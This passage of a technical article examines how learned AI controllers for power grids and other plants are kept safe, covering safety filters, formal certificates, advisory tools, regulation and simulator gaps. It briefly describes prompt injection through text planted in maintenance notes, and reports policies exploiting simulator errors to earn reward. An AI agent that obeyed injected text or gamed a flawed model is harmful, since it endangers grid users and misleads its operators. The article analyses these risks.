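At 27°C, the agent may switch the cooling off. At 30°C it has to supply at least 600 kilowatts, at 31°C at least 800, and at 32°C the full 1,000. If the agent chooses 400 kilowatts at 30°C, the filter raises the command to 600.

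For many plants, as here, the rate of change of h varies linearly with the command. Finding the closest safe command is then a standard optimisation problem a computer can solve very quickly, even with many commands at once. Finding h is the hard part, because it has to describe a set in which the plant can stay, given the limits of its equipment.

The rule for the hall fails this test, because it lets the agent switch off all the cooling at 27°C, and the chillers would then restart too late. The barrier function has to include the state of the chillers as well as the temperature. When a command acts through a chain of equipment, engineers use higher-order barrier functions, which also limit how fast the plant can approach the boundary.

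Such chains are common on power grids, where a new setpoint passes through several controllers before it changes a generator's speed or voltage. Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, developed barrier functions for this case. If ω is a generator's speed and v is the voltage at a bus, they use

h_ω = (Δω_max)² − (ω − ω₀)² and h_v = (v − v_min)·(v_max − v)

The first is positive while the speed is within Δω_max of its nominal value ω₀, and the second is positive while the voltage is between its limits. According to Albustami and colleagues, earlier filters for power systems could not enforce limits on network voltages because their simplified equations eliminated those voltages. The new filter keeps the full equations.

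The team also checked the filter in advance with reachability analysis. This method calculates an envelope that contains every future the model allows, rather than simulating one future at a time. If the whole envelope stays within the limits, so does every future inside it. The team certified the filter this way for two standard test grids, the larger of which has 39 buses.

The proof assumes that disturbances stay within known bounds and change smoothly. It applies only between switching events and while no device reaches a hard limit, so it would not cover the line disconnection that began the 2006 blackout. The certificate covers the grid's response to gradual changes such as forecast errors, and operators would still need other protection against sudden failures.

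### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter avoids calculating the whole safe set. It checks a command by looking for a plan that would bring the plant to safety afterwards. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, set up the following problem, which the filter solves at every step:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_agent‖

subject to, for each step i from 0 to N − 1:

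- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), so the plan follows the model
- xᵢ and uᵢ stay within the limits on states and commands

and x_N lies in the terminal set

The plan starts from the plant's current state x₀ and covers N steps. The terminal set is a small group of states in which a simple controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. If the agent's command can be the first step of such a plan, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise the filter uses the closest command that can.

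The filter also stores the rest of the plan. If it cannot find a new plan at the next step, it follows the stored one, which ends in the terminal set. Safety therefore requires one good plan at the start, rather than a new one at every step, and a model that predicts the results correctly.

In the battery example, suppose the battery holds 45 kilowatt-hours two and a half hours before the deadline. The filter plans in half-hour steps, and the terminal set is any charge of at least 80 kilowatt-hours, at which the battery can stay idle. The agent selects a command to sell at 20 kilowatts for half an hour. That would leave 35 kilowatt-hours, and the remaining four half-hours of charging would bring the battery only to 75. The closest command from which the battery can still reach 80 is to sell at 10 kilowatts, which leaves 40.

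Errors in the model accumulate over the plan. If the charger might deliver 5% less than its rating, four half-hours add only 38 kilowatt-hours, so the battery must hold 42 before they begin. The filter can then allow a sale at no more than 6 kilowatts. Wabersich and Zeilinger handle uncertainty similarly, by making the limits stricter for steps further ahead. They guarantee that the plant stays within its limits at all times with a probability the engineer chooses. They demonstrated the filter on a simulated pendulum.

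Results can be worse on hardware. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) compares three controllers on a seven-joint robot arm that had to avoid an obstacle. A safety filter achieved a safety rate of only 40%. The paper's own method, which includes the safety limit in its planning from the start, reached 80%, which would still be far too low for a grid.

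### A shield on a simulated grid

Power grids are a difficult case for filters because a single switching action can change the flow on many lines at once. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, published in April 2026 by Gitesh Malik of Delhi Technological University, tests a shield in the Grid2Op simulator. Before each action takes effect, the shield simulates it one step ahead. If any line would exceed its limit, the shield replaces the action with another.

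Malik trained all the agents on a small 14-bus grid. Some had a single policy that chose actions directly. Others had two layers, with a policy that proposed a general change to the grid's layout and a second layer that carried it out. Each run lasted at most 200 steps, or about 17 hours at five minutes per step. The peak loading is the highest line loading in a run, averaged over the runs:

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per run |
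|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, normal conditions | Agent alone | 164 | 0.92 | – |
| | Agent with shield | 188 | 0.89 | – |
| | Random safe actions | 102 | 0.96 | – |
| Small grid, forced line outage | Agent alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Agent with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Two-layer agent with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid, no retraining | Agent alone | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
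| | Two-layer agent alone | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Two-layer agent with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The best evidence for the shield is the outage test, in which it tripled the ordinary agent's survival time. But the average peak loading was still 1.14, and the shield was meant to keep it at or below 1. The two-layer agent faced the same kind of outage with a peak of 0.85, so the outages alone don't explain the overload. A likely reason is that the shield checks only one step ahead. Like the battery at 30 kilowatt-hours, the grid could reach a state that was still within its limits but had no safe action left. Malik accepts that preventing overloads that develop over several steps may require predicting further ahead.

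The two-layer agent did best in the outage test, but the shield overruled it only once in four runs, so most of the improvement probably came from the agent. The test did not include a two-layer agent without a shield, so the results don't show how much each contributed. On the large grid, every controller survived all 200 steps, including the agent without a shield, so survival there doesn't measure the shield's value.

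The samples are also small. Most tests used 20 or 30 runs, the paper elsewhere gives five as the standard number, and it doesn't report how much the results varied. The paper also contradicts itself. It gives the large grid 59 lines in one place and 118 buses in another, but a connected grid with 118 buses needs at least 117 lines. The shield's limit is 1.0 in the main text and 0.98 in the appendix. After a veto, the shield searches for the nearest safe action according to the main text, but does nothing according to the appendix.

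The same simulator was used to make the predictions and to test whether the grid survived, as in Akter and Nazaripouya's voltage experiments, so the results leave out the modelling errors that would arise on a real grid.

A working shield would also have more to check. To apply the N-1 criterion to a grid with 59 lines, it would need 60 power-flow calculations for each action, one for the intact grid and one for each possible line failure. Masking 240 actions would therefore take 14,400 calculations at every step, while replacement would need only 60 when the agent's first choice is safe. This is a strong practical reason to prefer replacement on large grids.

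### The case for proof

A proof made in advance would cover all of the policy's commands, whereas a filter decides on them one at a time while the plant is running. David Dalrymple argued for such proofs while directing Safeguarded AI, a £59 million research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) gives three reasons why testing is not enough for a power grid.

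Tests cover only a small fraction of possible situations. A policy may pass every test for equipment failures and every test for bad weather, then fail when a transformer overheats during a heatwave just as clouds reduce solar output. Fixing a policy after a failed test can also create new faults. If a policy wrongly shuts down a power station when demand is high, engineers might forbid shutdowns above a certain demand, and the new rule could block a necessary emergency shutdown. Finally, a policy's behaviour in past tests cannot guarantee how it will behave in the future.

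Dalrymple compares this with nuclear power, where regulators often require the chance of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 10,000 per year. To show this with 95% confidence through testing, engineers would need about 30,000 simulated years without a failure, and the simulation would have to include rare events as often as they happen in reality.

Controllers in use today fall well short of this standard. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) reviews learned control of particle accelerators, where agents already operate real machines. All of these systems handle safety by applying penalties, ending a run after a violation, or limiting commands to a cautious range, and none has a formal guarantee.

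### What a certificate would say

A certificate is a piece of mathematical evidence that a policy meets a written safety requirement. A small, trusted program can check it without knowing how anyone found it. The requirement might take this form:

starting anywhere in X₀, with disturbances in W: P( x₀, x₁, …, x_T all lie in S ) ≥ 1 − ε

X₀ is the set of permitted starting states, S is the safe set, T is the length of time covered and ε is the acceptable risk. For a grid, the statement might read: "If the grid starts in a state that meets the N-1 criterion, demand stays within 3% of its forecast, and at most one line fails, then the chance of an overload in the next 24 hours is below one in a million."

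The unstable deviation gives a complete example. Suppose the policy sets the command to −0.4x, and disturbances add at most 0.1 per step. Then

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2·xₜ − 0.4·xₜ + wₜ = 0.8·xₜ + wₜ

The certificate is the range from −2 to 2. From any point in it, the next deviation is at most 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 = 1.7, which is still in the range. The command never exceeds 0.8, so the equipment can deliver it. These two checks prove that a deviation that starts in the range never leaves it, which simulation cannot prove however many runs are made.

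The proof also depends on the 20% growth figure. If the real deviation grows by 40% per step, the same policy gives xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + wₜ, and a deviation of 2 can become 2.1. The proof is still valid, but its model no longer matches the plant. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require a conformant model, one that includes every behaviour of the real system that matters for safety. They write that provably safe methods do not apply where nobody can supply such a model.

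A neural network makes the proof harder because the checker has to bound the network's output for every state in the range, not just at sample points. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, accepts in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that a direct proof may be out of reach for a neural network that keeps a power grid stable. Ammann proposes training a second network to act as the certificate, much as an engineer would choose a barrier function by hand. Finding a certificate takes a lot of computing but checking it takes far less, so AI systems can do the search without anyone having to trust them.

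This division of work leaves people responsible for the requirement and the model. Even a flawless proof gives no assurance about an important limit that the requirement leaves out, and the cooling trials showed how hard it is to write down every limit. Ammann expects that, as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the requirements and assumptions, and wants tools that help people find gaps in them.

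Dalrymple's plan includes monitoring after the agent goes into service, to check that conditions still match the model. In the grid example, the certificate stops applying when demand is 4% above forecast, even if every line is still within its limit. Ammann describes a system in which one certificate covers a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together. The proof then also has to cover the handover to the backup controller, including whether it can act in time.

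### Safeguarded AI and SAGEflex

ARIA originally planned to demonstrate certified AI controllers in physical systems such as energy grids. It has since changed direction twice. In late 2025, it cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI for writing proofs, because general-purpose models were improving faster than expected. It moved the plan's £18 million budget to general tools for modelling and proof.

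ARIA then shifted its applications from physical control to cybersecurity and dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme needs results sooner and that information technology projects produce them faster. Dalrymple gives the example of a firewall with a proof of correctness, which could protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, existing projects on physical systems will run to their planned end. The programme finishes at the end of 2027. Ammann still lists grid modelling and the scheduling of generation among possible later uses.

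These decisions mean that the best-known programme for certified AI control is now putting most of its effort elsewhere, so the grid application that Dalrymple described in 2025 may not exist until others build it. ARIA's stated reasons concern the pace of AI and the urgency of cyberattacks, so the decisions are not evidence that proofs for power grids are impossible.

One of the projects on physical systems is SAGEflex at the University of Oxford, led by the power-systems engineer Thomas Morstyn with the machine-learning researcher Jakob Foerster. It studies how to manage electricity load with electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. According to the university's *SAGEflex* page, one central computer cannot schedule millions of these devices because the calculations and communication would be too demanding, so the team wants to use many learning agents that coordinate with one another. Power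 companies have not adopted such agents, and the team attributes this to the lack of safety guarantees.

The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding* lists three planned outputs: precise safety requirements, a graded series of test problems, and software for designing and comparing safe agents. These would give researchers a common standard for judging a certificate. The requirements have to cover the agents together, as the transformer example shows. If the agents at three car parks each detect the same 300 kilowatts of free capacity and each use all of it, the transformer carries 1,600 kilowatts even though every agent has passed its own check.

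## Fifth position: let the agent advise and people decide

Engineers have to specify ranges, thresholds, models and written requirements before the agent starts work, and they may leave something out of any of them. Under the fifth position, an advisory agent suggests commands, and a trained operator who might notice the omission decides whether to accept, change or refuse them. In closed-loop control, the agent's commands take effect automatically.

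Part of the case is that a grid company has to answer for a blackout and cannot pass that duty to a program. Bessa, in *AINETUS*, a presentation on AI assistants for power grids and other critical networks, states that people remain accountable even though they increasingly need AI to turn large volumes of data into quick recommendations. Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022), from the Dutch grid operator TenneT, its French counterpart RTE and Delft University of Technology, write in *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* that operators in such a highly regulated industry must be able to justify their actions.

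Rare events are another reason to let people decide. The worst blackouts start in situations that rarely appear in an agent's training, but an operator may know things that no sensor measures. A maintenance crew may have phoned to say it is running late, or a wildfire may be moving towards a line that is still working normally.

The operator also loses little by refusing a suggestion, because the grid stays as it was and the operator falls back on ordinary procedures. An agent whose suggestions are useless one time in five would be unacceptable in direct control, but it could still be a helpful adviser if the operator can tell which ones are useless.

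People make mistakes too, and advice can prevent some of them. In 2006, E.ON Netz disconnected its line without properly checking how power flows would change. A tool that simulated the switching first could have shown how close the neighbouring line would come to its protection setting.

### How an advisory tool works

A typical tool would work in six steps:

1. It reads the present state of the grid and the forecasts for the next few hours.
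2. It looks for trouble, such as a line that will be overloaded at noon or would be if another line failed.
3. The agent proposes several actions that might help.
4. A power-flow simulator calculates the result of each action, including the N-1 check.
5. The tool ranks the actions and explains what each would change.
6. The operator chooses one, or none, and sends the commands through the normal control system.

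Suppose a line will probably exceed its limit in an hour. The tool simulates each option under 20 versions of the weather and demand forecast and displays these illustrative results:

| Option | Average peak loading | Peak loading in the worst tenth of forecasts | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.08 | 1.15 | None |
| A: reconfigure one substation | 0.93 | 1.04 | None |
| B: reconfigure two substations | 0.95 | 0.98 | None |
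| C: redispatch two power stations | 0.90 | 0.95 | €20,000 |

On average results, A looks better than B. In the worst tenth of forecasts, here the worst two, A leaves an overload and B doesn't. The measure in that column is the conditional value at risk:

CVaR = E[ L | L is among the worst 10% of outcomes ]

where L is the peak loading. Viebahn and colleagues describe it as a typical way to make an agent avoid rare but serious outcomes during training. It serves equally well for ranking advice. The operator might still reject B because a crew is working in one of the two substations, and pay for C.

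Advice with several steps needs extra care. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a review by NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, warns that operators must carry out an optimal set of switching actions in full, because the effect of doing only some of them bears no relation to the predicted benefit. If the operator of this grid is interrupted halfway through option B, the grid is left in a layout that the table does not describe. The tool should therefore simulate the intermediate layouts too.

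The predictions can also be wrong. To save time, many tools use a simplified power-flow calculation that leaves out voltage. NESO puts its error at usually 1–2% and at most about 25%. If the predicted loading is 0.95, the true loading could be 0.97 with a 2% error or 1.19 with a 25% error. The full calculation takes about 18 times as long on a grid the size of Britain's, so developers often use the simplified one to search and the full one to check the results.

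### Pilots at TenneT and RTE

Viebahn and colleagues tested a learned adviser on a model of TenneT's 110-kilovolt grid in the northern Netherlands. Cheap land there has attracted many solar parks, and TenneT has few options for redispatch. In a simulated day from the near future, the grid's usual layout led to large overloads.

The researchers gave the tool control of only seven substations, but there were still about 200 ways to change one substation, 15,000 layouts with two changes and 600,000 with three. At one second per calculation, checking all the three-change layouts would take a week. A simple program that picked the best single change at each moment reduced the overloads but could not eliminate them. A reinforcement learning agent that planned ahead eliminated them all. It also found several solutions, some with two changed substations and some with three, so operators would have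 had a choice. The result covers one simulated day, and no operator had to act on the advice.

An adviser is more useful if it can warn the operator when its advice is doubtful. RTE and its partners tested this in a 2021 competition, in which each agent had to control a simulated grid and report its confidence. Until then, even the best agents in the competition series had failed in more than 30% of test scenarios, and according to Viebahn and colleagues, the alarms based on confidence were no more successful. Human judgement may help. *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024), from PNNL, the US laboratory that developed the emergency load-shedding agents, describes a test of a machine-learning model trained on data from the eastern North American grid. In that test, experts' confidence ratings predicted behaviour that the model's own scores missed.

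The European project AI4REALNET, which Bessa coordinates, is developing these ideas further with RTE and TenneT as partners. It has a budget of about €4 million and runs until March 2027. Its software combines agents that work in Grid2Op with a screen that shows the grid in real time, warns of risks and lists suggestions that operators can adopt. A separate program is meant to predict when an agent is about to fail. In early 2026, the team was testing the parts within the project and planned to combine them on a virtual machine at RTE in April.

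In a talk prepared for a September 2026 energy-software conference in Berlin, Jendrian (2026), an engineer at the Technical University of Munich and the company Nodus Software, describes connecting learned agents to PowSyBl, an open-source toolkit for grid analysis. The agents learn which switches to operate after a line or other component fails. Jendrian's model includes the individual breakers and disconnectors in a substation, which many research simulators reduce to two bars and a list of connections. The agents can therefore suggest switch operations that an operator could carry out, and masks remove invalid combinations.

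During training, PowSyBl runs its N-1 analysis on each proposed action. The planned demonstration lets a user start the same analysis from a control panel and see the effect of the suggested actions on a map coloured by line loading. An operator can then judge the advice with a familiar calculation instead of trusting a neural network. The demonstration uses SimBench, a public test network, so its data has none of the gaps and contradictions found in a real control room.

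Tools already in service are less advanced. NESO finds topology tools at least partly in operation at 13 grid companies, with evidence of savings of up to $100 million. Only a handful of companies have begun to use machine learning in these tools. At most companies, a support team runs the simulations by hand and advises the operators. The screens are poorly suited to control rooms, and the tools are not connected to the main control software. No tool yet handles overloads, voltage and stability together in a way that is automatic, accurate and large-scale. NESO estimates that full automation would take several years and cost £50–100 million.

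### The cost of checking advice

Advice saves work only if checking it takes less effort than finding a solution without it. Suppose an agent makes a suggestion every five minutes, and an operator needs two minutes to check each one. That is 288 suggestions and 9.6 hours of checking a day. A tool that alerts operators only when it predicts trouble is less of a burden, but it can raise false alarms. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies in seven countries, warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error.

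Operators may also start to approve suggestions by habit, a tendency known as automation bias. If one suggestion in 1,000 is harmful, the agent makes a harmful one about every three and a half days. An operator who catches 90% of them lets one through about every five weeks. If months of good advice make the operator less attentive, so that they catch only 50%, one gets through about every week.

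A better agent can make the problem worse, because the operator sees fewer errors and has less reason to look for them. Suppose the agent improves tenfold, so that only one suggestion in 10,000 is harmful, but the operator now catches just 10% of those. A harmful action still gets through about every five and a half weeks, almost as often as with the worse agent and the attentive operator.

The operator's check is also less independent than it appears if it uses the same data as the agent. Suppose the grid model shows a disconnected line as in service. The agent's suggestion, the simulated result and the explanation will be consistent with one another, but all will be wrong. CISA recommends training staff to compare AI outputs with other evidence, such as separate sensors, voltage readings or what they can see and hear at the equipment.

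Reliance on advice also weakens the argument about rare events. CISA warns that staff may lose the manual skills they would need if the AI failed. An operator who has approved suggestions for five years may have to run the grid without them during a rare emergency. Regular practice without the tool can preserve these skills, but it takes up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

Some events happen too fast for people to act on advice. The timing condition for a fallback controller applies here too, with added time for people to read, decide and act. Grid operators have 30 minutes after a line fails, which is enough to compare several options. But the load-shedding agents have only seconds after a fault, and a tokamak's coils need new commands thousands of times a second. In these cases, people can decide only in advance, as the researchers at TCV did when they inspected a ramp-down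 schedule before the experiment.

### Swissgrid's Optimizer

Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's high-voltage grid, moved a control-room tool from advice to direct control, as Google had done with its cooling system. Steiner describes the change in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, published on Swissgrid's website.

Actual generation and consumption always differ somewhat from the schedule, for example because a weather forecast was wrong. Swissgrid corrects the difference with balancing energy, which suppliers offer at various prices. Operators used to estimate how much the grid would need and decide which offers to activate. They had all the necessary data but often lacked time to analyse it on a busy shift, so they could not always find the cheapest solution.

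The Optimizer grew out of several master's theses. Jacob Tran, Swissgrid's head of development, recalls that turning them into a product was the real challenge. The first version supported the operators' decisions and left the activation to them. The operators were sceptical, since they had done the job for decades. They hardly used the tool, partly because it took so much time. The project team held open discussions about the obstacles. Swissgrid then brought interns into the control centre to help, and use of the tool increased.

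At a joint meeting, the teams decided to try it. With management's attention and a shared aim to use the Optimizer as much as possible, they turned it into an autopilot and put it into service between January and May 2025. The software now predicts how much balancing energy the grid will need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them automatically. Operators monitor the overall situation and regularly check the results. Swissgrid plans to extend the software to other parts of the balancing process.

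Steiner works in Swissgrid's communications department, gives no figures for savings or errors, and does not explain what happens when the autopilot fails or what kind of algorithm it uses. The article is therefore weak evidence of how well automatic activation works, but better evidence about advice. Swissgrid believed in its tool, but its own operators left it unused because each recommendation meant extra work.

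Activating balancing energy is also easier to automate than switching. The Optimizer chooses from offers that suppliers have already made, and if it activates too much, it or an operator can correct the amount soon afterwards. Faster automatic controls steady the frequency in the meantime. A wrong switching action can start a cascade before anyone has time to reverse it. Swissgrid's operators gave up the chance to refuse each activation in advance, but for balancing energy, correcting it afterwards is usually good enough.

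### Language models as assistants

Operators could also ask a large language model for advice in ordinary words. CISA finds that companies typically use these models in their business networks, possibly with data exported from the control system, while simpler predictive models run closer to the equipment. Because language models can invent plausible but false information, CISA concludes that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment.

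One way to reduce the risk is to have the model call a grid simulator. An operator might ask, "What happens if we lose the northern line at six o'clock?" The model turns the question into a power-flow calculation, runs it and summarises the result. The numbers then come from the simulator, but the model might still pick the wrong line, use the wrong hour's forecast or leave a warning out of its summary. The screen should therefore show the exact case the simulator ran, along with its original results.

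Attackers can exploit an assistant that reads text from many sources by hiding instructions in that text, such as in a maintenance note. CISA lists this attack, called prompt injection, as a risk. If the model can only run simulations, the damage is limited to bad advice. If it can also send commands, it needs the same limits, filters and independent protection as any other agent.

### What the rules require

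The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in the supply of electricity. Such a system must keep automatic logs and allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing it must be able to disregard or override its output and to stop it, and they must be aware of automation bias. These duties do not yet apply to grid systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers postponed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

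The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows what counts as a safety component. According to its introductory text, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, but not if it is intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation.

The provider's stated purpose therefore matters more than whether a person approves each command. An advisory tool for preventing dangerous overloads might have a safety function even if it cannot operate any switches, while an autopilot that acts directly on the grid might have none if an EU grid company uses it only to buy balancing energy cheaply. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* reports that the European Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, which bear on such cases, were still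 a draft in July 2026.

The CISA guidance, which is not binding, advises owners of critical infrastructure to limit, but does not forbid, AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. Where companies do use AI, CISA wants a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. It also encourages companies to send data out of the control network for the AI to use, instead of giving the AI lasting access to that network. This arrangement suits an advisory agent, which needs only data, but a closed-loop agent also needs a path back to the equipment, which an attacker could use.

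In North America, NERC's mandatory standards require grid companies to staff their real-time reliability positions with certified operators. Software can support those operators but cannot be certified in their place. On 17 September 2026, New York's regulators launched an audit of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports their concern that greater use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure.

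### Records of what the agent did

Many utilities may struggle to answer an auditor's questions. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert says that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, and the true share is unknown. CISA notes that a robust audit trail of AI decisions may be difficult to produce even where regulations require one. Writing about automated decisions in general, Piernot says in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the company that has to explain a decision may not hold the evidence. A utility that rents its agent from a supplier could easily be in this position.

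To reconstruct a grid agent's advice, an investigator would need:

- the measurements and forecasts as the agent received them, including any errors
- the exact version of the policy, the grid model and the safety limits
- the options on the operator's screen, with their predicted results
- the operator's decision, its time and the reason for it
- the commands that reached the equipment, and how the grid responded

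Storage is a small part of the problem. If an agent reads 10,000 measurements of 8 bytes each every five minutes, a year of inputs takes up about 8.4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Keeping track of versions is harder. The DeepMind and Trane team retrained its networks daily in its cooling trials, which would mean 365 versions in a year.

An investigator with complete records, including any random numbers the policy used, can rerun the policy on the same inputs and get the same suggestion. This establishes what the agent read and did. To find out why, the investigator can change one input at a time. If the suggestion changes only when a particular voltage reading does, that reading was probably decisive. The answer is less complete than a person's explanation, but anyone can repeat the test.

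The same records can show whether people are really deciding. An operator who accepts 99.9% of suggestions within five seconds is probably not checking them. The company can measure this directly by inserting harmful suggestions into training exercises and counting how many the operators refuse.

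## Is the simulator accurate where it matters?

Operators who check an agent's advice in a power-flow simulation rely on a model of the grid, as do the engineers who train the agent, build its safety filter or prove that it will stay within limits. If they all use the same model, one error can mislead them all. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how the simulator and the plant respond to the same command. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* gives two causes. The simulator may get some of the physics wrong, and the plant may change after engineers build the simulator. Particle accelerators, for example, drift as temperatures vary, parts settle and radiation damages components.

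On the TCV tokamak, policies trained in a simplified simulator controlled real plasmas without any retuning, which supports the view that simulators can be accurate enough for control. The main objection is that a simulator can be accurate in almost every state and still be wrong in the few that determine whether the plant is safe.

### Ordinary operation and the limits

Take a single power line that feeds a town. Let p be the town's demand as a fraction of the most the line can deliver, and V the voltage at the town as a fraction of the voltage at the other end. If the line has no resistance and the town draws no reactive power, then

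V² = ½ ( 1 + √(1 − p²) )

Suppose an engineer doesn't use this formula, but fits a straight line to measurements from ordinary days, when demand is between 20% and 40% of the maximum:

| Demand | Real voltage | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 30% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| 40% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| 60% | 94.9% | 96.3% |
| 80% | 89.4% | 94.7% |
| 100% | 70.7% | 93.1% |

The model is almost perfect on ordinary days, and its error grows only as the line approaches its maximum. Beyond 100% of that maximum, the formula has no solution because the voltage collapses, but the fitted model still predicts a voltage of about 93%.

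Suppose an agent earns reward for every car it charges, as long as the voltage stays at or above 95%. In the fitted model, it can raise demand to 76% of the maximum without breaking that limit. The real voltage at that demand is about 91%, and it falls to 95% when demand is only 59% of the maximum. Because charging more cars earns more reward, the agent has pushed the line out of the region where the model is accurate. More data from ordinary days would not have revealed the problem, and operators have few measurements from the dangerous region because they try to stay out of it.

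### Why training finds the simulator's mistakes

Even random errors that average out to zero become a problem once an algorithm picks the best of many policies. Suppose 100 policies would each save 10% of a cooling plant's energy, and the simulator misjudges each one independently, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The policy that looks best will appear to save about 15%. Among 10,000 such policies, the best will appear to save nearly 18%, though it really saves 10% like all the others. In general, if Ĵ(π) is a policy's score in the simulator and J(π) its score on the plant,

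E[ max Ĵ(π) ] ≥ max J(π)

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this effect simulation optimisation bias. It arises when policies are evaluated during training on a limited number of simulator variants, which differ in properties such as mass or friction. The paper derives an upper bound on how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one. This bound shrinks as the number of variants grows, but adding variants doesn't correct an error that all of them share.

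A robotic fish built at ETH Zurich shows how a policy exploits such a mistake. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained its policy in a simple model of water that has no wake and calculates thrust only from the tail's speed at that instant. For a stroke of amplitude A and frequency f,

speed = A · 2πf, and thrust ∝ speed²

In this model, a 20° stroke once a second produces the same thrust as a 2° stroke ten times a second. Real fish swim with large strokes that shed vortices. When the policy could command the motor directly, it settled on a rapid flutter. The team had fitted the water model to strokes of 1 to 4 cycles per second, and 56% of the power in the flutter's tail velocity lay above that range. Limiting the motor's speed didn't help, because the policy made the strokes smaller and faster to reach the same speed.

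The team solved the problem by restricting the action set. The policy now chooses the size, frequency and offset of a rhythmic stroke, and software caps the frequency at the top of the measured range. In simulation, this kept 97% of the power within the range. On its first deployment in an outdoor pool, the real fish came within 5 centimetres of the target in 11 of 22 undisturbed trials and 5 of 8 disturbed ones. Its wide turning circle caused many of the misses. The flutter might have worked on the real fish, but the researchers never tried it and had no measurements to justify relying on it.

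This is a good argument for combining the first two positions. If the agent can only give commands that keep the plant in well-measured states, the simulator only has to be accurate in those states. The TCV team similarly used rewards to steer its agent away from conditions it knew the simulator handled badly. But a limit also has to be implemented correctly on the hardware. A scaling error set the cap on the real fish at 6 cycles per second instead of the 4 used in training.

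Exploitation can be worse when the simulator is a neural network trained on recordings. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined such a simulator for a four-legged robot. The public recording contained 200 seconds of walking without a fall. Singh trained several simulators on it and then trained walking policies inside them. There, at most 0.2% of 512 runs ended in a fall. In a conventional physics simulator, the same policies fell in all 80 runs. The policies' states and commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a policy that could walk.

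Singh did not use a real robot, but the same problem would arise with real physical systems. Recordings of flawless walking contain no information about falling. A grid model trained only on control-room records would have the same weakness, because grids rarely run with severe overloads and almost never collapse.

### What steady-state grid simulators leave out

Simulators based on power-flow equations can represent an overload that has never happened, which makes them safer to train in than a model learned from records. Their weakness is what happens between one steady state and the next. According to its documentation, Grid2Op focuses on decisions that a person could make today, roughly once a minute, and doesn't aim to simulate fast automatic controls. Researchers can connect it to a solver that follows the grid's motion in detail, but with the usual steady-state solver an agent never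 meets several kinds of failure:

| What is missing | What the simulator uses instead | Failure the agent never meets |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in frequency | Time series in which supply and demand already balance | A sudden shortage triggers load shedding before the agent's next decision |
| The motion of generators | The settled state after each action | A generator falls out of step with the others within seconds |
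| Detailed protection settings | General rules for disconnecting overloaded lines | A relay trips on low voltage, or much earlier than the general rule |
| Fast inverter controls | A set output for each solar park, wind farm or battery | Many solar parks disconnect together during a voltage dip, or inverters make each other oscillate |
| Bad measurements | The exact state of the grid | A frozen sensor or a wrong switch position leads to a harmful command |

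The second row is easy to overlook. The power-flow equations may have a valid solution that the real grid never reaches, because a generator has already fallen out of sync with the rest. *AgentiGrid* (2026), which describes an AI agent that runs grid studies, points out that even in more detailed simulations, a completed run doesn't prove that the grid is stable. Engineers also have to examine frequency, voltage and the angles between the generators' rotors.

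Scoring can also hide problems. RL2Grid gives agents measurements of power output, demand and line loading, but not of frequency or voltage magnitude. Its reward and safety constraints cover overloads, disconnected lines, lost demand, isolated parts of the grid and cost. A policy could therefore score well while voltages were outside their limits, as long as the power-flow equations still had a solution.

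Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and call their benchmark a first step. Its time series are realistic but synthetic. It also tests failures with a simulated opponent that disconnects lines at random, whereas real operators must be able to withstand the loss of any single component (the N-1 standard). The largest grid has 186 lines and a simulated month has about 8,000 steps, so a full N-1 check of the lines alone would cover about 1.5 million cases. The random opponent tries only a small fraction of them, so a policy can complete the month without being tested on the failure it handles worst.

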